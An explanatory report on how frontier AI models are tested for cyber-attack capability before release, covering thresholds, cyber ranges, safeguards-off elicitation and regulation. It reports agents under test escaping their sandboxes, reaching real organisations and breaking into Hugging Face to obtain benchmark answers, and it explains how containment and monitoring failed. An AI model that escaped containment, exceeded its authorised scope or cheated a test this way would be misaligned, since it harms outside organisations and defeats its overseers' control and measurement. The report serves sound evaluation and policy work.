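# Requirements for testing cyber-capable AI models before release

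## What a cyber evaluation before release is for

A cyber capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack computer systems. Testers check whether the model can find a flaw in software, write code that exploits it, and use the access it gains to move deeper into a network. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests before they release a new model, and government institutes and specialist firms run their own on early copies. Defenders use the same skills to find and fix flaws, so the developer of a high-scoring model still has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards.

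OpenAI went through all of these decisions with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The company sets capability thresholds in advance and commits to stronger safeguards when a model meets them. A model meets the "Critical" cyber threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. In August, early test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met the threshold, and by the release date it had concluded that Astra did.

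OpenAI released the model anyway, on changed terms. Some of the measures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, apply to the company's own staff: encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring whenever the model uses tools, and alignment tests that can block internal use. Outside the company, OpenAI planned to open the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first and to more defenders later. Anthropic also limited access, by selling one underlying model in two forms. According to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*, Mythos 5 is restricted, while Fable 5 is public and has strong safeguards.

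If a test understates a model's abilities, the developer releases it with safeguards that are too weak, and if the test overstates them, defenders lose a useful tool. Security experts complained of such a loss in an open letter when US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw Fable 5. A good result also cannot certify that a model is safe. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) judged the science too new for that and called an evaluation a snapshot.

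### One run, from prompt to score

What testers put through its paces is an agent, a model connected to tools, such as a command line, that works through many steps on its own. A language model by itself only produces text. Software around it picks out the commands in that text, executes them on a computer and feeds the output back, and the model then writes its next command. The official US definition, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), has the same two parts: a generative model, and the software that gives it tools. (The three agencies are responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity.)

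The agent's target is a cyber range, a simulated network where attacks can be practised or measured without touching real systems. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, is supposed to stop the agent's actions from affecting the world outside. In *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, uses "testing harness" for the controls, tools, monitoring and workflows with which testers manage and observe an agent. ASD also uses "harness" for the planning and tool-use layer around a model that turns it into a capable system, but that layer is part of the agent the testing harness surrounds.

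One example is an evaluation that AISI began on 25 July 2026, whose set-up both AISI and OpenAI have described. AISI wanted to compare a new range with an existing one, so it ran seven models on both, for a total of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*. Staff placed the agents in virtual machines, which are software imitations of separate computers, to keep them away from AISI's other systems. They left internet access open so that the agents could download tools.

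According to OpenAI (2026), AISI then gave each agent a prompt instructing it to act as a cybersecurity expert, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves the attack worked. The prompt also listed the networks to attack and several systems that were off limits. Such lists help define the test's scope, which is the set of systems and actions that its operators have authorised. Anything an agent does outside the scope is an unsanctioned action.

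From there the agent works alone, often for hours. On The Last Ones, a range that AISI built to imitate a corporate network, a full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. A run ends when the agent finishes or exhausts its token budget, the cap on how much text it may read and write (a token is a word or a piece of one). AISI set the cap at 100 million tokens, and the scores of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, were still rising at that limit. The result therefore holds for that budget, and an attacker willing to pay for more tokens could expect to get further.

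A computer can check automatically whether an agent has found the flag, but scoring only the flag gives an attempt that stalled at step 31 the same mark as one that failed at step 1. AISI therefore also counts steps. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. In 2024, AISI had argued for this kind of partial credit so that evaluators could see how close a model is to a threshold before it crosses it. The result also supports repeating runs, since a tester who made only one attempt would probably have recorded a failure.

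Failures need careful interpretation. The same model could not finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the office-computing part and so never really tried the industrial part. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Many tests are much smaller than this. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the agent has one puzzle to solve. The institute keeps a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Irregular, a private testing lab, makes the same division in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, between "atomic" challenges with a single objective and longer scenarios that require an entire attack. Puzzles are easy to run and score, but they test skills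 one at a time, while a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives this lack of realism and complexity as one reason the institute moved to its own ranges.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Released products usually have a cyber classifier, a filter that blocks dangerous cyber requests or outputs. Developers often turn it off for capability tests. AISI can have the classifier turned off because it is a trusted testing partner, and it did so for the July runs.

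If the classifier had stayed on and blocked the agent's first command, the score would have been 0 steps out of 32. A model with no hacking ability could get that score, and so could a highly dangerous model whose filter worked during the test. The developer needs to know which it has to choose a filter of the right strength. Filters also leave the underlying ability in place, so it becomes available when users find "jailbreaks" (prompts that get past a model's restrictions) or when the developer lifts the restrictions for selected customers.

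Turning off the classifier is one part of elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. Models can also be trained to refuse, and that training can't be switched off, so in 2024 AISI asked developers for a "helpful only" version without it, alongside the version meant for the public. Testers also refine the prompts, supply better tools and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks. AISI wrote at the time that even with all of this, it was a long way from being able to say it had found the most a determined attacker could get out of a model.

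A test of the safeguards instead measures how hard it is to get dangerous help out of the model when its protections are working. The tester attacks the protections, and a refusal counts as a success for the safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI measured what share of a fixed set of hostile prompts the model refused. It then let automated attackers hold whole conversations with the model and adapt to its answers. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passed only if it withheld unsafe help in all *n*. This standard is strict. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the model would withstand 100 attempts only about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>).

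OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests without its production classifiers too, to measure the model's trained refusals separately from the other layers of protection. The label "safeguards off" therefore doesn't tell a reader whether a result measures capability or refusals. A model with a 99% refusal rate may still be able to hack, and completing 22 of 32 steps with the classifier off doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released product.

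### Who runs the tests

The developer has the model first, so it tests first, and it normally makes the release decision. Outside testers usually depend on the developer for early access and for the unfiltered version of the model.

AISI is the best known of them. It began building its evaluation team in November 2023, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, and took its present name in February 2025. Its US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the standards institute NIST. The name is new, and the centre's earlier initials, CAISI, still appear on some of its work. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's page on the centre, its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including cyber risks. It has few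 resources for this work. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Irregular works with OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments. It tested Astra together with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tracks how well AI performs software engineering tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. METR also reviews other people's work, and AISI has said it intends to have METR examine what went wrong in the July evaluation.

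### Realism against containment

Something did go wrong there. In the summer of 2026 agents under test reached real organisations during evaluations run by OpenAI, AISI and Irregular.

The conditions that make a test informative contributed a good deal to what happened. AISI gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and the testers removed the filters because real attackers look for ways around them. Long runs on hard tasks, with nobody approving each command, reveal the upper end of a model's ability, but they also give an agent time to try routes that its operators never thought of. No one had asked for an attack on outsiders. In AISI's analysis, the agents acted as they did to complete the task. In OpenAI's own incident, models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the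 safeguards on its released products would have prevented this. If so, the company had removed, for the sake of measurement, safeguards that would have stopped the harm.

The risk also grows as models become more capable. AISI had accepted open internet access for earlier generations, and it concedes that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Sealing the agent in completely would reduce the risk, but an agent without a real attacker's tools and connections may score lower than the attacker would, and the developer would then base its safeguards on the lower score. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin calls for ranges that look more like real production systems, and he also describes agents trying to get out of the sandboxes meant to hold them.

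Containment can make a test less realistic, but it also helps keep the results valid. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so to obtain the solution to the benchmark they were working on, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. This is cheating, which means getting a test's reward in a way that does not show the ability being measured. A serious containment failure can also stop testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident and could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October.

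A credible evaluation therefore has to meet three standards: the result is valid, the agent is contained, and outsiders can check both.

A valid result reflects what the model can do. Weak elicitation, a small token budget or a broken task will make the score too low. Cheating, or a cyber range with weaker defences than the networks it represents, will make it too high.

Containment means that the agent's effects stay within the scope even when the agent tries to go beyond it. Instructions in the prompt help, but ASD warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI likewise concluded from its own case that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test the boundaries.

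Outside checking is needed because the developer holds the evidence and has a financial interest in the release. The public cannot repeat the test because the unfiltered model is not for sale, so readers of a system card have to trust both the score and the claim that nothing escaped during testing. An outside tester removes part of the conflict of interest, but AISI was the outside tester in July, and its agents were active on the open internet for up to three days before a general security alarm, which was not designed to monitor the evaluation, detected them.

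## When a test is required, and by whom

Developers run most cyber evaluations because they have promised to in their published safety policies. Sixteen companies agreed to write such a policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. METR counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Governments have begun to add requirements of their own, but most of these still let the developer decide what to measure and which results are concerning.

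### Company thresholds

The policies centre on capability thresholds, though a company could instead base its thresholds on computing power or risk. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, compares these options. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, but more of it doesn't always make a model more dangerous. A threshold for risk itself, such as a certain probability of a certain amount of damage, would be the most direct, but the estimates are too uncertain to rely on. Capability is a compromise between the two, and companies choose it most often.

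To decide which models need attention, the Forum also suggests that a developer start with those that took a lot of computing power to train, then compare each with an older reference model to see whether it is materially more capable. Some rule like this is necessary because a capability threshold specifies how to respond to a test result but not when to test.

OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, is demanding, and a model can meet it in two ways. The first is to produce, without human help, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" that work against "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system is one that its owner has deliberately made difficult to attack.) The second is to carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on similarly hardened systems, given only a broad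 goal.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recorded Anthropic's threshold as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic's examples are finding new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware and running extensive, hard-to-detect network intrusions. Google DeepMind's threshold at the time, "Cyber uplift level 1", applies when a model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the model than without it.

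These thresholds cover different things. OpenAI's Critical level concerns what a model can do alone, while Anthropic's wording also covers a model that helps a person. A model that made skilled attackers much faster but could not work by itself might therefore meet Anthropic's threshold without reaching Critical. Google DeepMind's wording refers to harm in the world, which no cyber range can measure, so someone has to argue from a model's score to the harm it could cause. Meta's first threshold is the closest to a test that someone could build. It is the automated compromise, from start to finish, of a fully patched, corporate-scale network that requires more than a password to log in.

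The Forum sees companies converging on two dangers: models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that attack without any human help. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step. But companies have not agreed on how much uplift is "significant" or what counts as best-practice security in a target. Their policies also generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may gain less from a model but could do the most damage with it.

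Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that meets the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that meets the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

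### How the Critical threshold applied to Astra

OpenAI first applied the rule for Critical models to Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cyber capability. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

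OpenAI responded to the doubt without waiting for proof, pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and promised to recommend security controls to the outside organisations that would test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that development would stay slower until the right safeguards were in place. A later Axios article, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), calls the slowdown possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

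The firm designation came on 1 September, 25 days after the announcement. In the meantime, Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, a common problem with benchmarks. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, that had become public only between June and August. On this version, Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

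Those two finds were closer to the Critical definition than the perfect score was, since the definition concerns unknown flaws. The expert-led assessments were closer still, because Astra found new flaws in both a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. But the threshold requires "many" such systems, and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it described, but an outsider can't tell how it got from these examples to "many". OpenAI resolved the uncertainty in favor of caution, which caused weeks of delay.

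The company also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark in the Hugging Face incident, and surrounded them with security infrastructure as bait, which an agent could attack instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked it in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI already knew about this failure and had concentrated on getting Astra to respect restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in situations that nobody has thought to simulate.

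Training was delayed too. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds, which for a coding model means running code thousands of times. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure environments, and the largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

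Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the new safeguards might block users' legitimate tasks after release, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Why a test before release can come too late

CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* that one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A rule requiring a test before public release would not have applied to that prototype.

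Such a rule does not account for harm a model could do before customers have it. Developers give models tools and let them run code long before release, both in training and when their own staff use them. A model may also be less safe at this stage than the version later released. OpenAI acknowledges in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Before the summer, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every training run or other use of a model with tools.

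The Critical rule applies during development, which solves part of the problem. But it is still circular, because OpenAI has to test a model to learn that it is Critical, and an evaluation with safeguards off is one of the activities that need protection. Before the testers know the model's score, the environment for the first serious test therefore has to be secure enough for the most capable model they think they might have.

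On 28 September, OpenAI proposed an earlier check in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already use safety cases. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

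If developers adopted this, reviewers would ask why it is safe to keep training a model, rather than how well the finished model can hack. A cyber evaluation would supply part of the answer. However, OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. It was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into fixed practice. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out OpenAI's safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

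The AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view of the timing. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it wrote that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge during development itself. AISI wants to work with developers and other governments on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but it said it was not trying to impose requirements. Its statement and OpenAI's proposal therefore recommend earlier checks without obliging anyone to make them.

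### What the law requires

**United States, federal.** As CADE describes it, the executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to set up a classified process for benchmarking models with advanced cyber capabilities. The government may designate a model that exceeds its threshold a "covered frontier model". The developer may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order excludes licences, permits and mandatory pre-approval, and it gives the government no authority to delay or prevent a release.

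The White House has since completed a framework for carrying out the order and invited developers to discuss it. When CADE described the framework, the White House had not disclosed the thresholds, test methods or reporting procedures, so the public could not know which models would qualify or what would happen after a worrying result. Thirty days is also a short time. OpenAI took 25 days to move from publicly stating its doubt about Astra to making a firm designation, even though its staff already knew the model. An agency that used the full thirty days could inform a release decision, but it would be too late to affect the model's training. The government has stronger tools outside the framework. Export controls, for example, led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for a time.

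**European Union.** The EU imposes the most direct legal duty to evaluate models. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to a full risk assessment before a model goes on the EU market and to lighter evaluations at chosen points during development.

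The duty continues after release. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. The second condition matters for cyber testing because a model's hacking ability depends partly on the tools it can use.

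**California.** Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. Every year, the largest developers must publish a framework that sets out how they look for catastrophic risks, reduce them and oversee that work (Aesop Academy, 2026). The law does not prescribe a cyber range, a method or a passing score, but regulators and the public can hold developers to the approach they publish.

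In May 2026, OpenAI answered both sets of rules with a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers released models, and covers internal use only in some cases, in connection with the risk that a model evades oversight. TensorFeed notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework goes beyond what the law requires. The rule that restricted Astra during development was therefore largely self-imposed.

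**Proposals in Washington.** As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the proposals for binding federal rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes rules very different from the current arrangement. The standards institute NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The levels would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and each would require specific safeguards. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels.

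Independent examiners would also work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. This would address both weaknesses of the present system, because the government would define what counts as dangerous and examiners could watch development as it happened. Its success would depend on agencies writing more precise cyber thresholds than companies have so far.

**United Kingdom.** Britain has a strong testing body, AISI, but no law backs it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the House of Commons committee for business and science identified ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. It listed the lack of safety evidence before release separately from weak controls on training,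 internal use and containment, so a law that fixed the first might not fix the second.

### The Australian guidance on test environments

*Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published on 12 November 2026, addresses the second gap. It gives practical advice to organisations that run such tests themselves. ASD had already responded to the Hugging Face incident in July by drawing attention to the opportunities and emerging risks of capable AI agents (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

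ASD wrote the publication primarily for the senior leaders who authorise cyber capability testing and answer for its risks, such as chief information officers and chief information security officers. It is also meant for the security professionals and technical teams who build and operate the tests. ASD lists it for small and medium businesses as well as for government, large organisations and critical infrastructure. This breadth makes sense because a company can create the danger by connecting a capable model to tools and a network, even if it didn't train the model.

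The guidance covers measuring a model's cyber capability and testing a model or agent before an organisation uses it in its own cyber defence. It concentrates on higher-risk tests. A test is higher-risk if the model can execute code or has access to tools, credentials or networks, or if the testers have reduced or disabled its safeguards to see the full extent of its abilities. AISI's July evaluation met both conditions. The guidance does not cover production environments, where agents do their everyday work, and ASD has separate guidance for agentic AI in general.

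ASD puts four actions first:

- Work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. Security specialists call this threat modelling.
- Limit the agent's permissions, and give it short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke.
- Test the emergency shutdown procedure, and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop the test.
- Fix vulnerabilities, and use the lessons of incidents and earlier evaluations to improve later tests.

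ASD also discusses governance, monitoring, incident planning and human oversight. The listed actions follow from its warning against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. If the model's good behaviour can't be the main barrier, testers have to control what the model can reach and have a way to stop it when that control fails.

The list fits the summer's failures well. AISI had allowed weaker models open internet access and carried that decision over to stronger ones. New threat modelling for each generation would have forced someone to review the decision. A rehearsed shutdown would have helped less, at least at first, because nobody knew there was anything to shut down.

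ASD's publication is guidance. It creates no legal duty and carries no penalty, and developers and laboratories outside Australia have no formal reason to follow it. Its influence will depend on whether organisations adopt it voluntarily, or customers and regulators write it into contracts and rules.

### Testing the model and securing the test

Some of the duties described so far require or encourage a developer to find out what its model can do, and the rest concern the environment where the testing is done.

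| Instrument | Whom it binds | Testing the model | Safety of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, by its own choice | Assess models against High and Critical | Safeguards during development for Critical models |
| US executive order | Federal agencies; developers may opt in | Government access for up to 30 days before release to partners | Protection for the model and the developer's secrets |
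| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models; the Code binds only signatories | State-of-the-art evaluation and documented adversarial testing | Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish how they assess catastrophic risk; no set test | No specific rules for cyber ranges |
| ASD's guidance | Nobody | No duty to test | Threat modelling, limited permissions, a tested shutdown |

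"Security" means different things in the last column. The safeguards in the US order cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property during the government's tests, and mainly protect a valuable model from people who might steal or leak it. The AI Act's cybersecurity duty has much the same emphasis. An environment could meet both requirements and still let an agent out, because keeping intruders out does not necessarily stop traffic from leaving. ASD's guidance directly addresses the risk of an agent getting out, but it is the only instrument in the table that is not binding on anyone.

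The binding duties apply to developers, but other organisations also run dangerous tests. AISI was evaluating other companies' models in July, so neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's duties on model providers governed how it set up its range. The security controls that OpenAI promised to its outside testers in August could fill some of this gap, but they are recommendations from a company to organisations meant to be independent of it.

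OpenAI has since called for legislation requiring model developers, the services that host models, the organisations that deploy them and the people who use them to secure the systems they control (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, October 2026). Under such a law, an outside tester would presumably count as a user and so have to secure its own cyber range.

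## Building a range that resembles a real network

The meaning of a test score depends largely on the target the agent is given to attack. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the agent starts with the information that there is a flaw to find. On a range, it starts at one point in a network and has to work out which other machines exist, which it can reach, and which are worth attacking, when some of them give no further access.

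The steps also depend on one another, so an agent that can't take over the second machine is never tested on the fifth. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each of 32 steps, and only one try at each, would finish the whole chain about 19% of the time (0.95<sup>32</sup>). To finish 80% of the time, it would need a success rate above 99% at every step. Real agents can retry, so this is only an illustration, but it helps explain why a model can look much stronger on puzzles than on a range. In April 2026, AISI found that Mythos Preview solved its expert-level puzzles 73% of the time and completed The Last Ones in 30% of attempts.

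### AISI's two ranges

In March 2026, AISI reported on tests of seven language models on two custom-built ranges. A security company helped design and build them, according to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network). The news site The Decoder reports that the agent starts without passwords or other credentials and has to reach a protected database. The agent starts inside the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in from the internet. The other, Cooling Tower, is an industrial range with seven steps.

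Each range has an intended route divided into steps. On The Last Ones, the steps are grouped into nine milestones (The Decoder reproduces AISI's chart of them). The steps don't all take the same amount of work. Cooling Tower, which has seven steps, remained unsolved after a model had completed all 32 steps on The Last Ones, so a model that averages 16 steps there isn't necessarily halfway to a full attack. A stalled run is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

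AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that an attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 at list prices with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. It estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models whose weights anyone can download. Ten attempts with Opus 4.6 would cost about $850, so the price of the model alone does not explain why testers usually stop at ten.

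GPT-4o stopped making progress early in its runs. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, completed roughly 11 steps, about as many as GLM-5.2 did later. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April, and GPT-5.5 followed within weeks (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave higher figures for both. The US centre, publishing under its earlier initials as CAISI (2026), then worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *It was in the system card*, by the blogger onyxdigital, quotes AISI's findings on Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's safety report.

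| Model | Results published | Attempts that completed The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| GPT-5.5, first report | April 2026 | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| GPT-5.5, second report | May 2026 | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 (10%) |
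| Claude Opus 5, early version | July 2026 | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Luck can't explain the rise from none to eight successes, but ten attempts are too few to rank the best models. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds in 8 of 10 could have a rate from about 44% to 97%. The change in GPT-5.5's score is a difference of one run.

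Step counts let CAISI place Kimi K3 well below the strongest US models with more confidence than completion rates alone would have allowed. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. Opus 4.6 had almost the same average as Kimi K3 but never completed the attack, which Kimi K3 did once.

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as often as the older one and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its estimate of what the best systems can do. Outside testers often get an early version, so their scores may be too low for the released model. Repeating at least part of the test on the final version would show whether they are.

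### AgentCyberRange

AISI has not made The Last Ones public, so other researchers can't rerun its tests. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (2026) presents an open alternative, which Liu, Dai and colleagues built at Fudan University in China with six senior security experts.

It has two parts. In the first, the agent attacks 15 real web applications from outside. They contain 110 flaws, of which 18 were unknown to the public, 56 were already public and 36 were added by the researchers. In the second, the agent starts from one or more exposed machines and tries to spread through one of eight simulated company networks, which have 156 machines in total. Of these machines, 43 are on an intended attack route, and the other 113 (72%) are decoys and supporting services. An agent can reach most of a network only through machines it has already taken over, so it has to choose where to go next without seeing the whole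 network.

The scoring software checks for evidence of each attack instead of relying on the agent's own report of success. On the company networks, the agent has to leave a marker file on each machine it takes over, and the software looks for these files. If a task requires administrator rights, the file has to be in a folder that only an administrator can write to. For the web applications, the software looks for the effect of the attack, such as a random string that the agent could have read only from the database. It also checks that the agent used the flaw in question, because an application may have several of the same type and one success shouldn't count for all of them. This strictness prevents false successes, but the researchers acknowledge that it may miss partial progress and valid routes they did not foresee.

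The researchers tested six combinations of a model and the software that runs it. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best. It solved an average of 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks over three attempts, and solved 28.2% and 43.9% at least once. Claude Opus 4.7 came second on the network tasks with 15.0%, but this excludes 12 runs in which it refused to continue. Unlike the institutes, the researchers tested models that could still refuse, and they note that refusals may lower the measured performance.

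When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a map of the network, its score hardly changed (32.5%), but when they also told it which weaknesses were there, its score rose to 46.3%. The hard part was apparently recognising which machines were worth attacking. The agents spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, and after taking over a machine they often failed to search it for information that would have led them further. An agent designed for penetration testing (authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences) failed on the same tasks. In the web applications, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away from the start page but only 11% of those that were six away.

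GPT-5.5's 31.7% in the Fudan tests and its 20% to 30% on AISI's The Last Ones measure different things, although they look similar. AISI's figure is the share of attempts that finished an entire attack. The Fudan figure is the share of tasks solved, and an agent can score on a network without controlling all of it. The limits also differed, with each Fudan attempt on a network ending after 500 steps or two hours.

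### Which results carry over to real networks

AISI concluded from the first completions of The Last Ones only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, mainly because of what its ranges leave out.

The biggest omission from The Last Ones is an active defender. Nobody watches the network, locks accounts or disconnects a machine that behaves strangely, and there is no defensive software to get past. Four of AgentCyberRange's eight networks require agents to get past defences, and on selected networks another AI agent plays the defender and reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. GPT-5.5 still made progress on a defended network but did not take full control of it. However, a simulated defender is limited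 by the ability of the model that plays it, and an experienced security team might respond quite differently.

Results from Irregular suggest that leaving defenders out of a range can distort comparisons between models. In its short, single-objective challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% both in network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% respectively for GPT-5.6 Sol. In avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Tests on a range without defenders would show that attacking had improved, but not that evasion had barely improved.

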